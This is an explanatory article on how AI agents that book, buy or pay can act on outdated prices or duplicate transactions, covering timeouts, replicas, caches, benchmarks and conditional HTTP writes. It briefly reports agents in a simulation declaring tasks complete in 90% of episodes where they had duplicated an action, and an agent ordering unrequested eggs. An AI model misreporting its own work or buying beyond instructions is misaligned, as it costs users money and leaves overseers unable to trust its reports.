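# How AI agents should handle possibly stale state before irreversible transactions

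## What goes wrong when an AI agent buys, books or pays on outdated information?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as searching a website, filling in a form or paying, and other software carries them out. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) gives the example of email, where a chatbot helps someone draft a reply, while an agent can read the incoming message, work out an answer and send it. An agent that buys, books or transfers money relies on facts it read earlier, such as a price or a balance, which may have changed since. It may also never learn whether a request it sent worked.

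A hypothetical hotel booking shows both problems. A user tells an agent to book one room for two nights for at most 400 euros in total. The agent reads the hotel's listing, which shows one room left at a total price of 380 euros. Forty seconds later it sends the booking request. The request times out, meaning that the agent's software stops waiting without receiving a confirmation.

The first problem is that another guest may have taken the room, or the hotel may have raised the price to 430 euros, in the 40 seconds before the request. The agent would then be acting on stale state, meaning information that no longer matches the system it describes. The second problem is that once the request goes out, the agent does not know whether its user now has a room, even if the price and room count were still correct at that moment.

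Outdated prices and duplicate bookings need different remedies. Rereading the price just before booking helps with outdated prices but doesn't prevent duplicates. To prevent those, some services accept an identifier with each request, called an idempotency key, so that a repeated request takes effect only once. The key doesn't correct an outdated price, so an agent that uses one can still book at the wrong price.

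### What the user stands to lose

A price change does not always matter. If the room now costs 395 euros, the agent's information is stale but the booking is still within the user's limit. If the room costs 430 euros and the hotel's system charges the price in force when the request arrives, the booking exceeds the limit.

If the room has gone, the hotel refuses the request, which is fairly harmless as long as the agent receives the refusal. It costs more if the agent has already bought a non-refundable train ticket because the room had looked available. The user can also end up with no booking if the agent gives up after the timeout when a second attempt would have worked. If the agent does try again and both attempts succeed, the user pays 760 euros for a single stay.

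A retry can book a second room even when the hotel had only one left, because another guest may cancel between the two attempts. A worse error can occur when the first request books the last room but the reply is lost. The agent tries again, and the hotel answers that it is full because of the agent's own booking. The agent takes this as proof that the first attempt failed and books a different hotel, so the user pays for both.

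### From the model to the hotel's records

To book a room, the language model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and its details, such as the room, dates and guest. The software around the model, known as the harness, sends the call to the hotel's service and adds the reply to the text the model reads next. If no reply arrives within a set time, the harness gives the model an error message instead.

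The transaction takes effect at the commit, which in the example is when the hotel's database records the reservation. The agent can learn of the commit only through a message or by looking it up afterwards.

An order can still fail after an AI agent has confirmed it to the customer. Sadanani, in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, describes this as one of the problems that the payments company Stripe met while connecting shops to AI agents. The seller's older software rejects the order after a fraud check, and someone then has to work out how to tell the customer.

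The harm from a wrong booking depends on how hard it is to undo. If a room has free cancellation, the user loses almost nothing as long as the agent notices the mistake in time. At a non-refundable rate, the same mistake costs 380 euros. Other bookings fall in between, with a cancellation fee or a refund that depends on the staff's goodwill. In practice, a transaction is irreversible for an agent if the agent cannot cancel it by itself at little or no cost after committing. A booking that takes three calls and a complaint to refund therefore counts as irreversible, even if the user eventually gets the money back.

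### Why a timeout does not reveal what happened

A booking involves at least two messages, a request to the hotel's system and a reply after the system acts on it. If the reply is lost, which engineers call a lost acknowledgement, the room is booked but the harness receives no confirmation before the time limit runs out. The harness also times out if the request is lost and no room is booked, so it can't distinguish the two cases from the timeout alone.

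The request may also be queued and commit after the agent has stopped waiting, which is called a late commit. Or the hotel may have refused the request, but the refusal never reached the agent.

| What happened at the hotel | If the agent sends the request again | If the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | One booking, if the room and the price still hold | No booking |
| The hotel booked the room, but its reply never arrived | A second booking, or a refusal that looks like failure | One booking that the user may not know about |
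| The request is still on its way | Possibly two bookings | A booking may appear after the agent has reported failure |
| The hotel refused, but its refusal never arrived | Probably another refusal | No booking |

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) calls two hidden outcomes, s and s′, "observation-equivalent" if the response o that the agent receives is equally likely under both, P(o | s) = P(o | s′), and if every lookup made before the effect becomes visible also returns the same result under both. When a request times out, it may never have taken effect, it may have taken effect but the reply was lost, or it may still be in progress. These three outcomes are observation-equivalent, and nothing in the error message distinguishes them. The agent can collect more evidence by looking up the state, waiting or asking a person, or it can choose an action that is safe in all three cases.

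Collecting evidence before retrying often works. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies cases in which an action takes effect but the agent receives an error, a timeout or an old reading. It proposes that the harness check whether the desired result already exists before trying again. In the hotel example, the harness would look through the user's reservations. If the booking is there, the agent can stop. If it isn't, the agent still can't tell whether the booking failed, because the original request may still be on its way or the list may lag behind the hotel's records.

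Doing nothing can also be a mistake. As *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out, a retry risks a duplicate, but holding back can leave the task undone. An unfinished booking is worse than a duplicate for a user who lands at midnight with no room, while a duplicate is probably worse when the agent is transferring someone's savings.

Li also lists cases in which a request takes effect only in part, or more than once. For example, the network can deliver a single booking request twice. The agent then receives an ordinary confirmation and, unlike with a timeout, gets no warning that anything went wrong.

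### How an agent differs from a person at a checkout

People who shop online already have these problems. They double-click on "pay", and someone who goes to look for a credit card can easily take longer than 40 seconds. But several things make the problems worse for agents.

A person usually sees the final total when pressing the button, but an agent works from a copy of the page, which still shows 380 euros even if the hotel has since changed the price. Each further step takes the model some seconds of computation (inference), and comparing five hotels takes many steps. If the agent then chooses the first hotel it looked at, it is using the oldest price it has. Sadanani writes that an agent has to know that a product is in stock "right now, not 15 minutes ago", and reports that one platform asked whether Stripe's stock checks were accurate to the millisecond. Products with variants are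 harder still, because every combination of size and color has its own stock. The same is true of hotels with several room types.

An agent may also have to wait for the user's approval, which can take far longer than any computation. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), users of Meta's agent Muse can close the app while it compares products, and it asks for their approval at checkout. The longer the user takes to respond, the older the price is.

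Automatic retries are a second difference. Ordinary network software often resends failed requests automatically. With an agent, both the harness and the model can do this, and the harness's retries may not be visible to the model. Li tested this in LIMBO, a simulation of six services (including billing, email and support tickets) that injects faults into agents' requests and keeps a ledger of every action that took effect. An episode passed only if the agent completed the task, damaged no unrelated record and caused no action to happen more often than required. A double charge counted as a failure even if the agent later refunded the money. When the software resent failed requests without showing the model, the pass rate fell from 72% to 50%.

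This finding applies to hidden retries, not to harnesses in general. Li also ran the same model in three production harnesses and a minimal one, and all four behaved almost identically.

Problems can also arise when several agents act at once. Two agents that work for the same household can each read the same instruction, see the same 400 euros of unspent budget and book a room. Neither could detect the double booking by checking its own work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a payment service meant for agents in three of the company's products, so one person could in time have several agents drawing on the same card. Agents working for different users also compete, and any number of them can see that a hotel has one room left.

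Information that an agent remembers between sessions can also go stale, though more slowly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* advertises an agent that learns from its conversations with the user. A remembered preference for a quiet room will probably stay accurate but a remembered price will not, and nothing in the stored text distinguishes the two unless the software also saves when and where the agent read it. Missing memories cause problems too. If the record of the timed-out booking does not carry over, an agent that resumes work on the trip the next morning has no reason to look for an existing reservation.

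### What agents can buy at the end of 2026

Consumer agents that can pay are new, and their makers mostly still require a person to approve each purchase. Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. Ortutay reported that it can open a browser, fill in forms and book travel. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by October users were giving agents their card numbers and home addresses for flights and dinner reservations. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes agents that fill a grocery cart and pay for it. When Muse reached the UK in November, Meta required separate approval for every purchase, even if the user had already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

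OpenAI launched its wallet on November 13, 2026, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token in place of the card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. The hotel example, with its 400-euro limit and no final approval by the user, is a purchase of this kind.

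On a smaller scale, agents already make payments that no human confirms. Sadanani describes agents that pay other services while working on a task, for instance a small charge for each stock check or delivery quote. Such agents may make thousands of these payment decisions a day, and each payment happens within the exchange between two programs. Stripe was offering this as a preview, using stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), and Sadanani calls it uncommon in traditional retail.

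Amazon blocks purchases by outside agents, the financial firms Schwab and JPMorgan also block them, and United Airlines has announced that it will stop them from booking tickets, Constantin reports. Walmart welcomes them. OpenAI warns that fraud systems can mistake an agent's legitimate purchase for a crime and decline or cancel it. The agent may then have a confirmation for something the user will not get. Most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*.

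### Incidents

Some strange purchases by agents are not caused by outdated information. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs that his agent had ordered even though they were not on the shopping list he had given it. No price or stock level had changed, and no order had gone through twice.

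Outdated and duplicated purchases are harder to spot than unwanted ones. An unwanted crate of eggs arrives at the door, but a second hotel reservation may show up only on the card statement, and a price 30 euros over the limit may go unnoticed unless somebody compares it with the original instruction. The agent's report is little help. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. Li's services are simulated and the faults deliberate, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents double-book in ordinary use. But it suggests that a company will miss most of these errors if it counts them by reading its agents' final messages.

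## How does an agent's information go out of date before it acts?

In the hotel example, the price can change in the 40 seconds before the agent sends its booking request. It may also have been out of date when the agent read it, because many websites show a stored copy of a price instead of fetching the current price from the hotel each time. The relevant age for the booking is the information's age when the agent read it plus the time the agent then took to act.

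### Prices that are already old

A travel site that sells rooms from other suppliers can store each price it receives in a cache and show it to later visitors until it expires. *PriceAggregator* (2020), which describes a system for fetching hotel prices, explains the trade-off in how long to keep them. Suppliers accept only a limited number of queries per second. If the site stores prices for longer, it can answer more searches from the cache and use its queries for other hotels, but more of the prices it shows are wrong. A site that shows 380 euros for a room that now costs 430 may therefore be working as its operators intended, since they accepted some wrong prices in order to show more hotels.

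The agent's own tools can add another cache, because agents often read web pages through a fetch tool run by the AI company, and that tool may return a saved copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) polled public web addresses every five minutes and compared the live values with what search agents reported. On most of these addresses, the median answer was nearly current for Google's agent, about an hour old for OpenAI's, about eight hours old for xAI's and about eleven hours old for Anthropic's. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic's is the time since the tool fetched the page, while the others are the time since the reported value stopped being live.

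A shopping agent that opens the hotel's site in a browser may not use such a tool. But one that researches with a fetch tool and then books based on the results could be relying on a price from earlier that day. The same researchers note that without a fetch time or a reliable error report, an outsider cannot confidently tell a stale answer from a wrong one. That is a good reason for the harness to save the fetch time with every price.

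Merchants can also send their prices to the AI company in advance. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, its documentation for merchants, generally recommends uploading the full product file once a day and sending updates in between. If a merchant skips the updates, ChatGPT can show yesterday's stock. At checkout, ChatGPT contacts the merchant's own system, which returns the current items, taxes and total, or an error if something is out of stock. An old price in the product file therefore does no harm as long as the agent compares the checkout total with the user's limit, though it still makes for a poor shopping experience. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies* relays a CNBC report that Instant Checkout, ChatGPT's built-in way to buy, did not always show real-time item information. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled the feature back and began moving purchases to retailers' own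 apps inside ChatGPT.

### Copies that have not caught up

Even the hotel's own system can return out-of-date information. Busy services keep several copies of their database, called replicas, so that many customers can read at once and the service keeps running if a machine fails. A new booking reaches one copy first and the others a little later.

Werner Vogels of Amazon sets out the usual terms in *Eventually Consistent* (All Things Distributed, 2008). Under strong consistency, every read after a completed update returns the new value. Under eventual consistency, a read may return an old value for a while, and the service guarantees only that all reads will eventually return the last value if nobody makes further updates. Vogels uses "inconsistency window" for the period between the update and the moment when every reader is sure to see it. When an agent checks whether its booking went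 through, the delay that matters is the visibility lag, the time between the commit and the moment a read can show it.

Whether a read can miss a recent change depends on the number of copies (N), the number that must confirm a change before the service reports it as complete (W), and the number that each read consults (R). If W + R > N, every read consults at least one copy that has the change. With three copies, W = 2 and R = 2 meet this condition. If there are two copies, and the service waits for one and reads from one, then W + R = N and a read may consult the copy that doesn't have the booking yet. Services choose such settings deliberately so that they can spread reads over many copies and keep accepting bookings when one copy is unreachable. An outside agent usually can't find out which settings a hotel uses.

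Some services offer an intermediate guarantee called read-your-writes consistency, under which a program that has made a change always sees that change in its later reads, although other programs may not. In practice the guarantee often holds only within a session and is lost if a failure ends that session. This is a problem for an agent because the harness may have to open a new session after a timeout, when the agent most needs to see its own booking. The guarantee also doesn't cover the user who looks up the reservation on a phone.

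In *Why Strong Consistency?*, Amazon Web Services engineer Brooker (2025) describes the problems programmers face without these guarantees. A program creates a record, immediately tries to read it and is told it does not exist, because the read went to a replica that had not yet received the record. Programmers work around this by retrying until the record appears. Even after it appears, the next read may go to another replica that does not have it yet. An agent that saw its booking a moment ago and now sees nothing could easily mistake this for a cancellation.

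Most remedies have to come from the service. Aurora DSQL, the database Brooker works on, attaches a time to each read, and a replica answers only after it has received every update up to that time, so some reads have to wait. If the service numbers its updates, a client can remember the highest version it has seen and discard any reading with a lower one. That prevents the booking from vanishing after the agent has seen it, but it doesn't make the booking appear any sooner.

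### Searches, lists and pending payments

One service can offer both current and delayed reads, and a harness cannot reliably tell them apart by the operation's name, because a list may be current at one service and delayed at another. Chargebee's *Read consistency* documents a billing service in which fetching a single record returns its current state, including every change completed before the request, while lists and filtered queries may return an earlier state or leave out a new record. At Stripe, lists are safe to use for current data, but searches are delayed. According to Stripe's *Search*, a new charge normally becomes searchable in under a minute, though an outage can make this longer, and the company tells developers not to search for a charge immediately after making it.

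After a timeout, the agent may be unable to fetch a single record because the identifier it needs was probably in the reply that never arrived. It then has to look through a list or run a search, which is the slower kind of read at many services.

With card payments, the bank often authorizes a payment first and sets the money aside, and the seller collects it later, in a step called capture. Until then, the user's account may show the amount as pending. An agent that counts only completed payments when calculating the remaining budget will overlook 380 euros that the hotel is about to collect. Stripe's search also selects payments by a stored copy of their status, which can be out of date, but displays their current status, so a search for payments awaiting capture can return some that have already succeeded.

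The following timeline shows visibility lag in the hotel example. It assumes the hotel books the room, its reply is lost, and the harness waits 30 seconds for an answer.

| Seconds after the agent read the listing | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads a total of 380 euros and one room left |
| 40 | The harness sends the booking request |
| 41 | The hotel's database records the booking, but the reply never arrives |
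| 70 | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout |
| 75 | The agent lists the user's reservations. The replica that answers does not have the booking yet, so the list is empty |
| 90 | The booking reaches the replica |
| 95 | The same lookup now shows the booking |

The visibility lag here is 49 seconds, from 41 to 90. An agent that takes the empty list at 75 seconds as proof of failure will try to book again. If it waits another 20 seconds before looking, it finds the reservation. But the agent can't know in advance that 20 seconds will be enough, and it would have to wait longer if the hotel's system had queued the request and committed it late.

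### The check-to-use gap

An agent's information can go out of date during the check-to-use gap, which is the time between reading a fact and acting on it, including any wait for the user. Security engineers call this problem time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). They first studied it in programs that checked a file's permissions and then opened the file by name, when that name could already refer to a different file.

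As a simple model, suppose a price changes at an average rate r, and a change is equally likely at every moment, whatever happened before. The chance of no change in a very short interval dt is then 1 − r × dt. Multiplying this over all the short intervals in a gap of length t gives exp(−rt), so the chance of at least one change is 1 − exp(−rt).

For a price that changes once an hour on average, the results are:

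| Total age of the price when the booking commits | Chance that it has changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |
| 40 seconds | 1.1% |
| 20 minutes | 28% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 11 hours | over 99.9% |

The 40-second delay in the hotel example is therefore a fairly small risk if the price was current when the agent read it. Waiting 20 minutes for the user's approval is about 25 times as risky. A copy of the page that was already an hour old when the agent read it is riskier than either, and speeding up the agent would hardly reduce that risk.

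The model's weak point is its assumption of a constant rate. Hotels may well change their prices in bursts, for example when a concert is announced or when rooms for a weekend begin to run out. Suppose a hotel makes 24 changes a day, all within one evening hour. The average is still one an hour, but an agent that books during that hour faces a 23% chance of a change in 40 seconds, while an agent that books in the morning faces none. Since people tend to book when others do, the average rate probably understates the risk.

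However, a change that stays within the user's limit does no harm, so the chance that the agent's information is stale, which the formula gives, is not the same as the chance that the booking goes wrong. Comparing several hotels raises the risk of a bad booking, because an agent that reads five prices and picks the lowest is more likely to pick one that is outdated and too low than one that is outdated and too high.

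### When a web page changes before the click

Many agents shop through an ordinary browser. They take a screenshot or read the page's code, decide what to do, and then click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens if the page changes after the agent reads it but before it clicks.

They define the problem using two states of the page, s₁ when the agent looks and s₂ when it clicks. Bind(a, s) is whatever the action a refers to in state s, which can be a button or a value such as a price. An error occurs when s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂), meaning that the page has changed and the same action now refers to something else. If only an advertisement at the bottom of the hotel's page changes, the first condition is met but the second is not, and the click is still correct. If the total changes from 380 to 430 euros, "book at the price shown" refers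 to a different price, although the button has not moved.

The DynWeb benchmark covers three kinds of change. The layout may shift, as when a late-loading advertisement displaces an item and the agent clicks the advertisement instead. The data may change while the layout stays the same. In one case, the user wants a plane ticket for at most $600, and the fare rises from $500 to $700 while the agent is deciding. Something may also expire, such as a one-time login code. The benchmark includes nine test pages where these changes happen on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites, including the rotating promotions on eBay's and Amazon's homepages and the Bitcoin price on CoinMarketCap.

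They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. Seven agents went wrong in every case. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) went wrong in nine, but not in the five layout cases. These three select a button by its identifier in the page's code, which helped because the action usually fails if the button is gone. Most of the others click at a position on the screen and hit whatever is there by then. Midscene reads the page's code but still clicks by position, and it did as badly as the agents that use only screenshots.

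Naming the button doesn't prevent errors caused by price changes, because the agent can click the right button after the price beside it has changed. Some of these failures were almost inevitable. CoinMarketCap updates its Bitcoin price every few seconds, and Jiang and colleagues report that a single reasoning step takes 5 to 15 seconds. With one update every three seconds on average, the formula above gives a 96% chance that the price changes during ten seconds of reasoning. A more careful model would not do better unless it were also much faster.

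### A check just before the click

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that runs while the model is thinking. It uses two standard browser functions, one to record changes to the page's text and structure and the other to record changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the click, the software checks the record. If there are any changes, it cancels the click and alerts the user. Otherwise, the click goes ahead.

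The researchers tested the monitor on one of the agents that had failed everywhere, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent went wrong in all 14 cases without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Warning the agent in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which isn't surprising, since the model still decides based on an earlier picture of the page.

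A final look at the record leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, compared with around 10 seconds of planning before. For a price that changes once an hour, the chance of a change within 0.13 seconds is about 1 in 28,000. The researchers also tried to make changes land in this gap. Planning took between 10 and 15 seconds in their setup, so they changed the page 13 seconds after the agent had looked at it. In 1,000 trials, 2 changes went undetected. When they picked a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds instead, 3 did.

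The failure count includes wrong actions but not canceled clicks, so an agent that never bought anything would also have zero failures. Cancellations could be frequent on real sites, because the monitor can detect that the page has changed, which is the first half of the definition, but can't judge whether the change affects the action. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates, such as refreshed advertisements, can trigger needless pauses and alerts. The monitor can also stop the agent from submitting an expired code, but it can't make the agent fast enough to submit a valid one.

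A more serious limitation for purchases is that the monitor watches only the page in the browser, not the hotel's database. If the hotel raises the price to 430 euros and the open page does not update, the monitor records nothing and the click goes ahead. DynWeb's price cases work because the test pages display the new price before the agent clicks. Many booking pages probably show a new price only after a reload, so on those pages the harness would have to request the price again.

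Jiang and colleagues also discuss having a model judge the resulting page after each action. This could catch an accidental click on an advertisement, which the agent can undo by going back. But if the agent booked a non-refundable rate by mistake, it would find the error only after the user had paid.

### Gaps between tool calls

Agents that use tool calls instead of a browser have the same problem between calls. To see how common it is, Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took the 66 user tasks that need at least two tool calls from AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office environments. They reviewed the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that in 56 of the 66, an earlier call reads something that a later call assumes is still true. The gap is thus a normal part of multi-step work, but their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench,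 doesn't measure how often anything changes during it.

Their most effective measure was to combine two calls into one tool, so that the software runs the second directly after the first without returning to the model. With all their measures in place, the average time between the calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The model had spent nearly all of the original gap reading the first result and writing the next call.

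For the hotel, a joined tool would read the current total and book immediately. The model couldn't check the total before booking, so someone would have to put the condition into the tool beforehand, such as "book only if the total is at most 400 euros". That is easy for a price limit but hard for a judgment like "book if the reviews still look good". The hotel's system would also still receive two requests, and another guest's booking could arrive between them, so the joined call that Lilienthal and Hong describe as atomic is indivisible only from the agent's side.

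Lilienthal and Hong found it difficult to detect risky pairs of calls automatically. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, descriptions of the available tools and asked it to label which pairs could form a risky sequence. A monitor that looked for these pairs while the agent worked found 25% of the risky cases in the correct sequences and 14% in the plans that the agent itself produced. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 and 0.57, respectively, at separating risky from safe sequences. They attribute these results to missing context, since a tool's description doesn't include what the user wants or what the agent plans to do with the result. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53.

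A current model would very likely label the pairs better, but purchases don't need this kind of detector. A booking tool's developer knows that the tool spends money and which facts justify spending it, and can require a fresh price for every call.

### Looking again or thinking again

When an agent may be working from an old reading, the harness can fetch a new one or ask the model to reconsider its plan. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. Their agent ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home. A quarter of the way through a task, the researchers replaced the agent's current observation with the one from two actions earlier. Later they split the run into identical copies. One continued as before, one took a fresh look at its surroundings, and one only replanned. Because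 everything else was the same, the researchers could attribute any difference in outcome to the intervention.

In a set of 67 tasks, having the agent observe the state again four actions after the stale observation raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points. Replanning raised it by 1.5 points, or one more successful task. This is unsurprising, since replanning doesn't update the observation.

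In another copy, the agent took the fresh look but the harness hid the result. This still raised success by 10.5 points and rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full fresh look had rescued, so most of the benefit did not depend on the new information. Perhaps the extra step was enough to get the agent unstuck, though the experiment doesn't establish this. An extra step alone can hardly correct an outdated price, because an agent that believes the room costs 380 euros will not discover by pausing that it costs 430.

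Fresh looks also caused failures. When the original observation was correct, an immediate fresh look lowered the success rate by 9.0 points and replanning lowered it by 14.9. In a larger set of 106 tasks, a fresh look after a stale observation turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. To limit this harm, Xiao and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict whether a fresh look would help and to trigger one only when the expected benefit outweighed the risk. Over 300 test runs, the success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, and the harness never interrupted a run whose observations were correct. A simpler rule, which triggered fresh looks about as often but only when something seemed wrong, raised the success rate by 2.0 points. The difference between the two gains is within the margin of error.

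A shopping agent should still reread the price before every non-refundable booking, because it can't undo the booking, whereas an agent in ALFWorld can pick an object up again after putting it in the wrong place. The harm also came from adding text to the model's context. A harness can avoid this by requesting the price itself, comparing it with the 400-euro limit in ordinary code, and involving the model only if the total is too high or the room has gone. No experiment here tested that arrangement.

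### What a second look cannot do

Having the harness ask the hotel for the price again immediately before booking helps only if the answer comes from the system that will accept the booking. If it comes from the same cache as the first answer, the agent gets the same old price with a newer timestamp. This is arguably worse than not checking again, because the price now seems to be confirmed.

Even a current answer describes the hotel's records as they were when the hotel's system read them, and those records can change while the answer travels to the harness and the booking request travels back. If this takes 0.2 seconds in all, a price that changes once an hour has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of changing in that time. A person who books a few hotels a year can ignore that risk, but a company whose agents make a million bookings a year should expect the price to have changed in around 56 of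 them, and in more if its requests sometimes wait in a queue.

A second check helps much less when facts change quickly. When tickets for a popular concert go on sale, the number left might change five times a second, which gives a 63% chance of a change within 0.2 seconds. A third check would not help, because someone else's booking can arrive between any check and the agent's booking as long as the two are separate messages. Only the hotel's system can prevent this, for example with a conditional write, which compares the current total with the agent's limit as part of recording the reservation.

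## What should be checked at the moment the transaction is made?

For decades, databases have supported conditional writes, which check a value and change it in one indivisible step. An agent can use one if the hotel lets customers attach a condition to a booking request. The next question is what that condition should be.

### Checking and booking in one step

The simplest form is compare-and-swap. The caller sends the value it expects to find and the value it wants to store, and the database stores the new value only if the current value matches the expected one. For the last room, the caller would send "change the number of rooms left from 1 to 0 if it is still 1". If two agents send this at the same moment, the database handles one request first. The other request fails because the number is now 0, so the hotel doesn't sell the room twice.

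A booking usually depends on several values. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) describes how a database can protect all of them by dividing a transaction into three phases. In the read phase, the program reads what it needs and prepares its changes on private copies. In the validation phase, the database checks whether any other transaction that has committed since the program began changed an item the program read. If one did, validation fails and the program starts again. Otherwise, the write phase makes the private copies public. In the simplest design, only one transaction at a time can go through validation and writing, so nothing can change between them.

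In the hotel example, R contains the total price and the number of rooms left. If another guest takes the room during the 40 seconds, that guest's transaction changes the number of rooms left, so the two sets overlap and the agent's booking fails.

The older alternative is locking, where a program gets exclusive access to records before it reads them. Kung and Robinson called their method optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. For example, if two programs each keep picking one of n records at random, they need a lock only about once in every n transactions. Locking suits agents even less than ordinary programs, since a hotel would have to turn other guests away while a model compares five hotels or the user is away. A reservation that expires automatically is a more practical form of locking.

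Agents don't fit the optimistic method perfectly either. Kung and Robinson expected transactions with very long read phases to be rare, and their database fails such a transaction if it no longer has the records needed to validate it. Nearly every agent has a very long read phase by database standards. *CoAgent* (2026), which proposes a way for several agents to work on shared files and systems, argues that locking and optimistic control both fall short for agents.

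A refusal also wastes time and compute if the model has to redo its work. In one test in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent edited while another reviewed, and the system dropped the reviewer's change in every session, after the model had produced it. Purchases are easier to handle because most of the research behind a booking remains valid when the price changes, so the harness can repeat just the last step.

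### One request from start to finish

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most online services use, has a standard way to make a request conditional. As Fielding (2022), in *HTTP Semantics*, explains, a server can label each version of a resource with an entity tag (ETag), a short string that changes when the content does. A client that wants its request to take effect only if the resource is unchanged sends the tag back in a header called If-Match. If the hotel supported this for its offers, a booking would go as follows:

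1. The harness requests the offer. The hotel returns a total of 380 euros, one room left and the tag "v17".
2. The harness saves the tag with the price, and the model decides to book.
3. Forty seconds after the reading, the harness sends the booking request with "v17" in the If-Match header.
4. The hotel's server makes its usual checks, such as whether the request is well formed. Just before recording the booking, it compares "v17" with the offer's current tag.
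5. If the tags match, the server records the booking, and the offer gets the new tag "v18".
6. If they differ, the server records nothing and normally returns the status code 412, "Precondition Failed".

After a 412, the harness has to fetch the offer again, because resending the request with the old tag will fail every time, according to http.dev's *If-Match*. If the new total is within the limit, the harness can send a new request with the new tag.

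This can take several attempts if the record changes quickly. If it changes at an average rate r and the delay between reading and writing is t, each attempt succeeds with probability exp(−rt), so the harness needs exp(rt) attempts on average. A price that changes once an hour requires barely more than one attempt. If the number of concert tickets left changes five times a second, a delay of 0.2 seconds means about 2.7 attempts. If the model spent ten seconds reconsidering before each attempt, it would practically never get a ticket, so ordinary code should do the rereading and resending. Kung and Robinson handle a transaction that keeps failing by running it once with everyone else locked out, but a ticket seller is unlikely to do that for a customer's agent.

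HTTP also lets the server report success instead of a 412 if the requested change seems to have been made already, perhaps by an earlier request whose reply was lost. This helps after a timeout but is risky when several clients send similar requests. Suppose two agents both ask the hotel to change the number of rooms left from 1 to 0. After the first agent gets the room, the server could find that the number is already 0 and report success to the second agent too. Fielding recommends that servers always return a 412 in cases like this. An agent that receives a 412 still can't tell whether another guest's booking or its own earlier request changed the record.

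If-Match protects the booking only if the server compares the tag and writes the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise two requests could both match the old tag and both go through. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes that no other program that can change the same data, including background jobs and administrators' tools, may do so between the comparison and the write. It also requires the server to reject any request without a condition, using status code 428, so an agent can't bypass the check by leaving out the header. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted standard.

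A tag is also valid only for the web address it came from. If the agent reads the price on the hotel's web page and books through a separate address meant for software, it can't use the page's tag for the booking, even if both addresses draw on the same database. Jurkovikj proposes an additional tag, sent in a new header, that works across addresses. But a server that doesn't support the header may ignore it and make the booking without checking the tag, so an agent should rely on this check only if the hotel states that it enforces it.

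### Version checks and precondition checks

If-Match is a version check, which means that the booking fails if the offer has changed in any way. A precondition check tests only the facts that justify the booking. For the hotel, the full precondition is:

- The total, including taxes and fees, is at most 400 euros.
- The dates are the two nights the user asked for.
- The room is of the type the agent chose.
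- The cancellation terms are the ones the agent read.
- The hotel has not yet made a booking for this request.

The last condition requires an identifier for the request, because the same user might want two rooms. Room availability isn't on the list because the hotel's system has to check it for every booking anyway.

| Change before the booking request arrives | Result with a version check | Result with a precondition check |
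|---|---|---|
| The total rises from 380 to 395 euros | Refusal | Booking |
| The hotel replaces a photo in the offer | Refusal | Booking |
| The total rises from 380 to 430 euros | Refusal | Refusal |
| Free cancellation becomes non-refundable | Refusal | Refusal |

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, make the same distinction with an agent that proposes an 80-pound refund when its limit is 100 pounds. If the limit falls to 90 while the agent waits for approval, there is a version conflict, but the refund is still allowed. If it falls to 50, there is also a decision conflict, because the refund is no longer justified.

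The ATR system stores the conditions behind each pending action and, after a version change, rechecks those that the change affects. It can then let the action proceed, update a minor detail such as a customer's name, send the agent back to planning, or block the action. ATR chose correctly in all 210,000 test runs, while a simpler rule of replanning after every version change replanned needlessly in all 84,000 runs with a harmless change. However, the runs repeat only 15 distinct cases, and the researchers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers. The result confirms that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't measure how many bookings ATR would save for a hotel.

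An agent can get much of this benefit from a hotel that supports only version checks. If the price rises to 395 euros, the hotel refuses the first request. The harness then rereads the offer, finds the total within the limit and resends the request with the new tag. This takes two extra exchanges with the hotel, the reread and the second booking request, but the user still gets the room.

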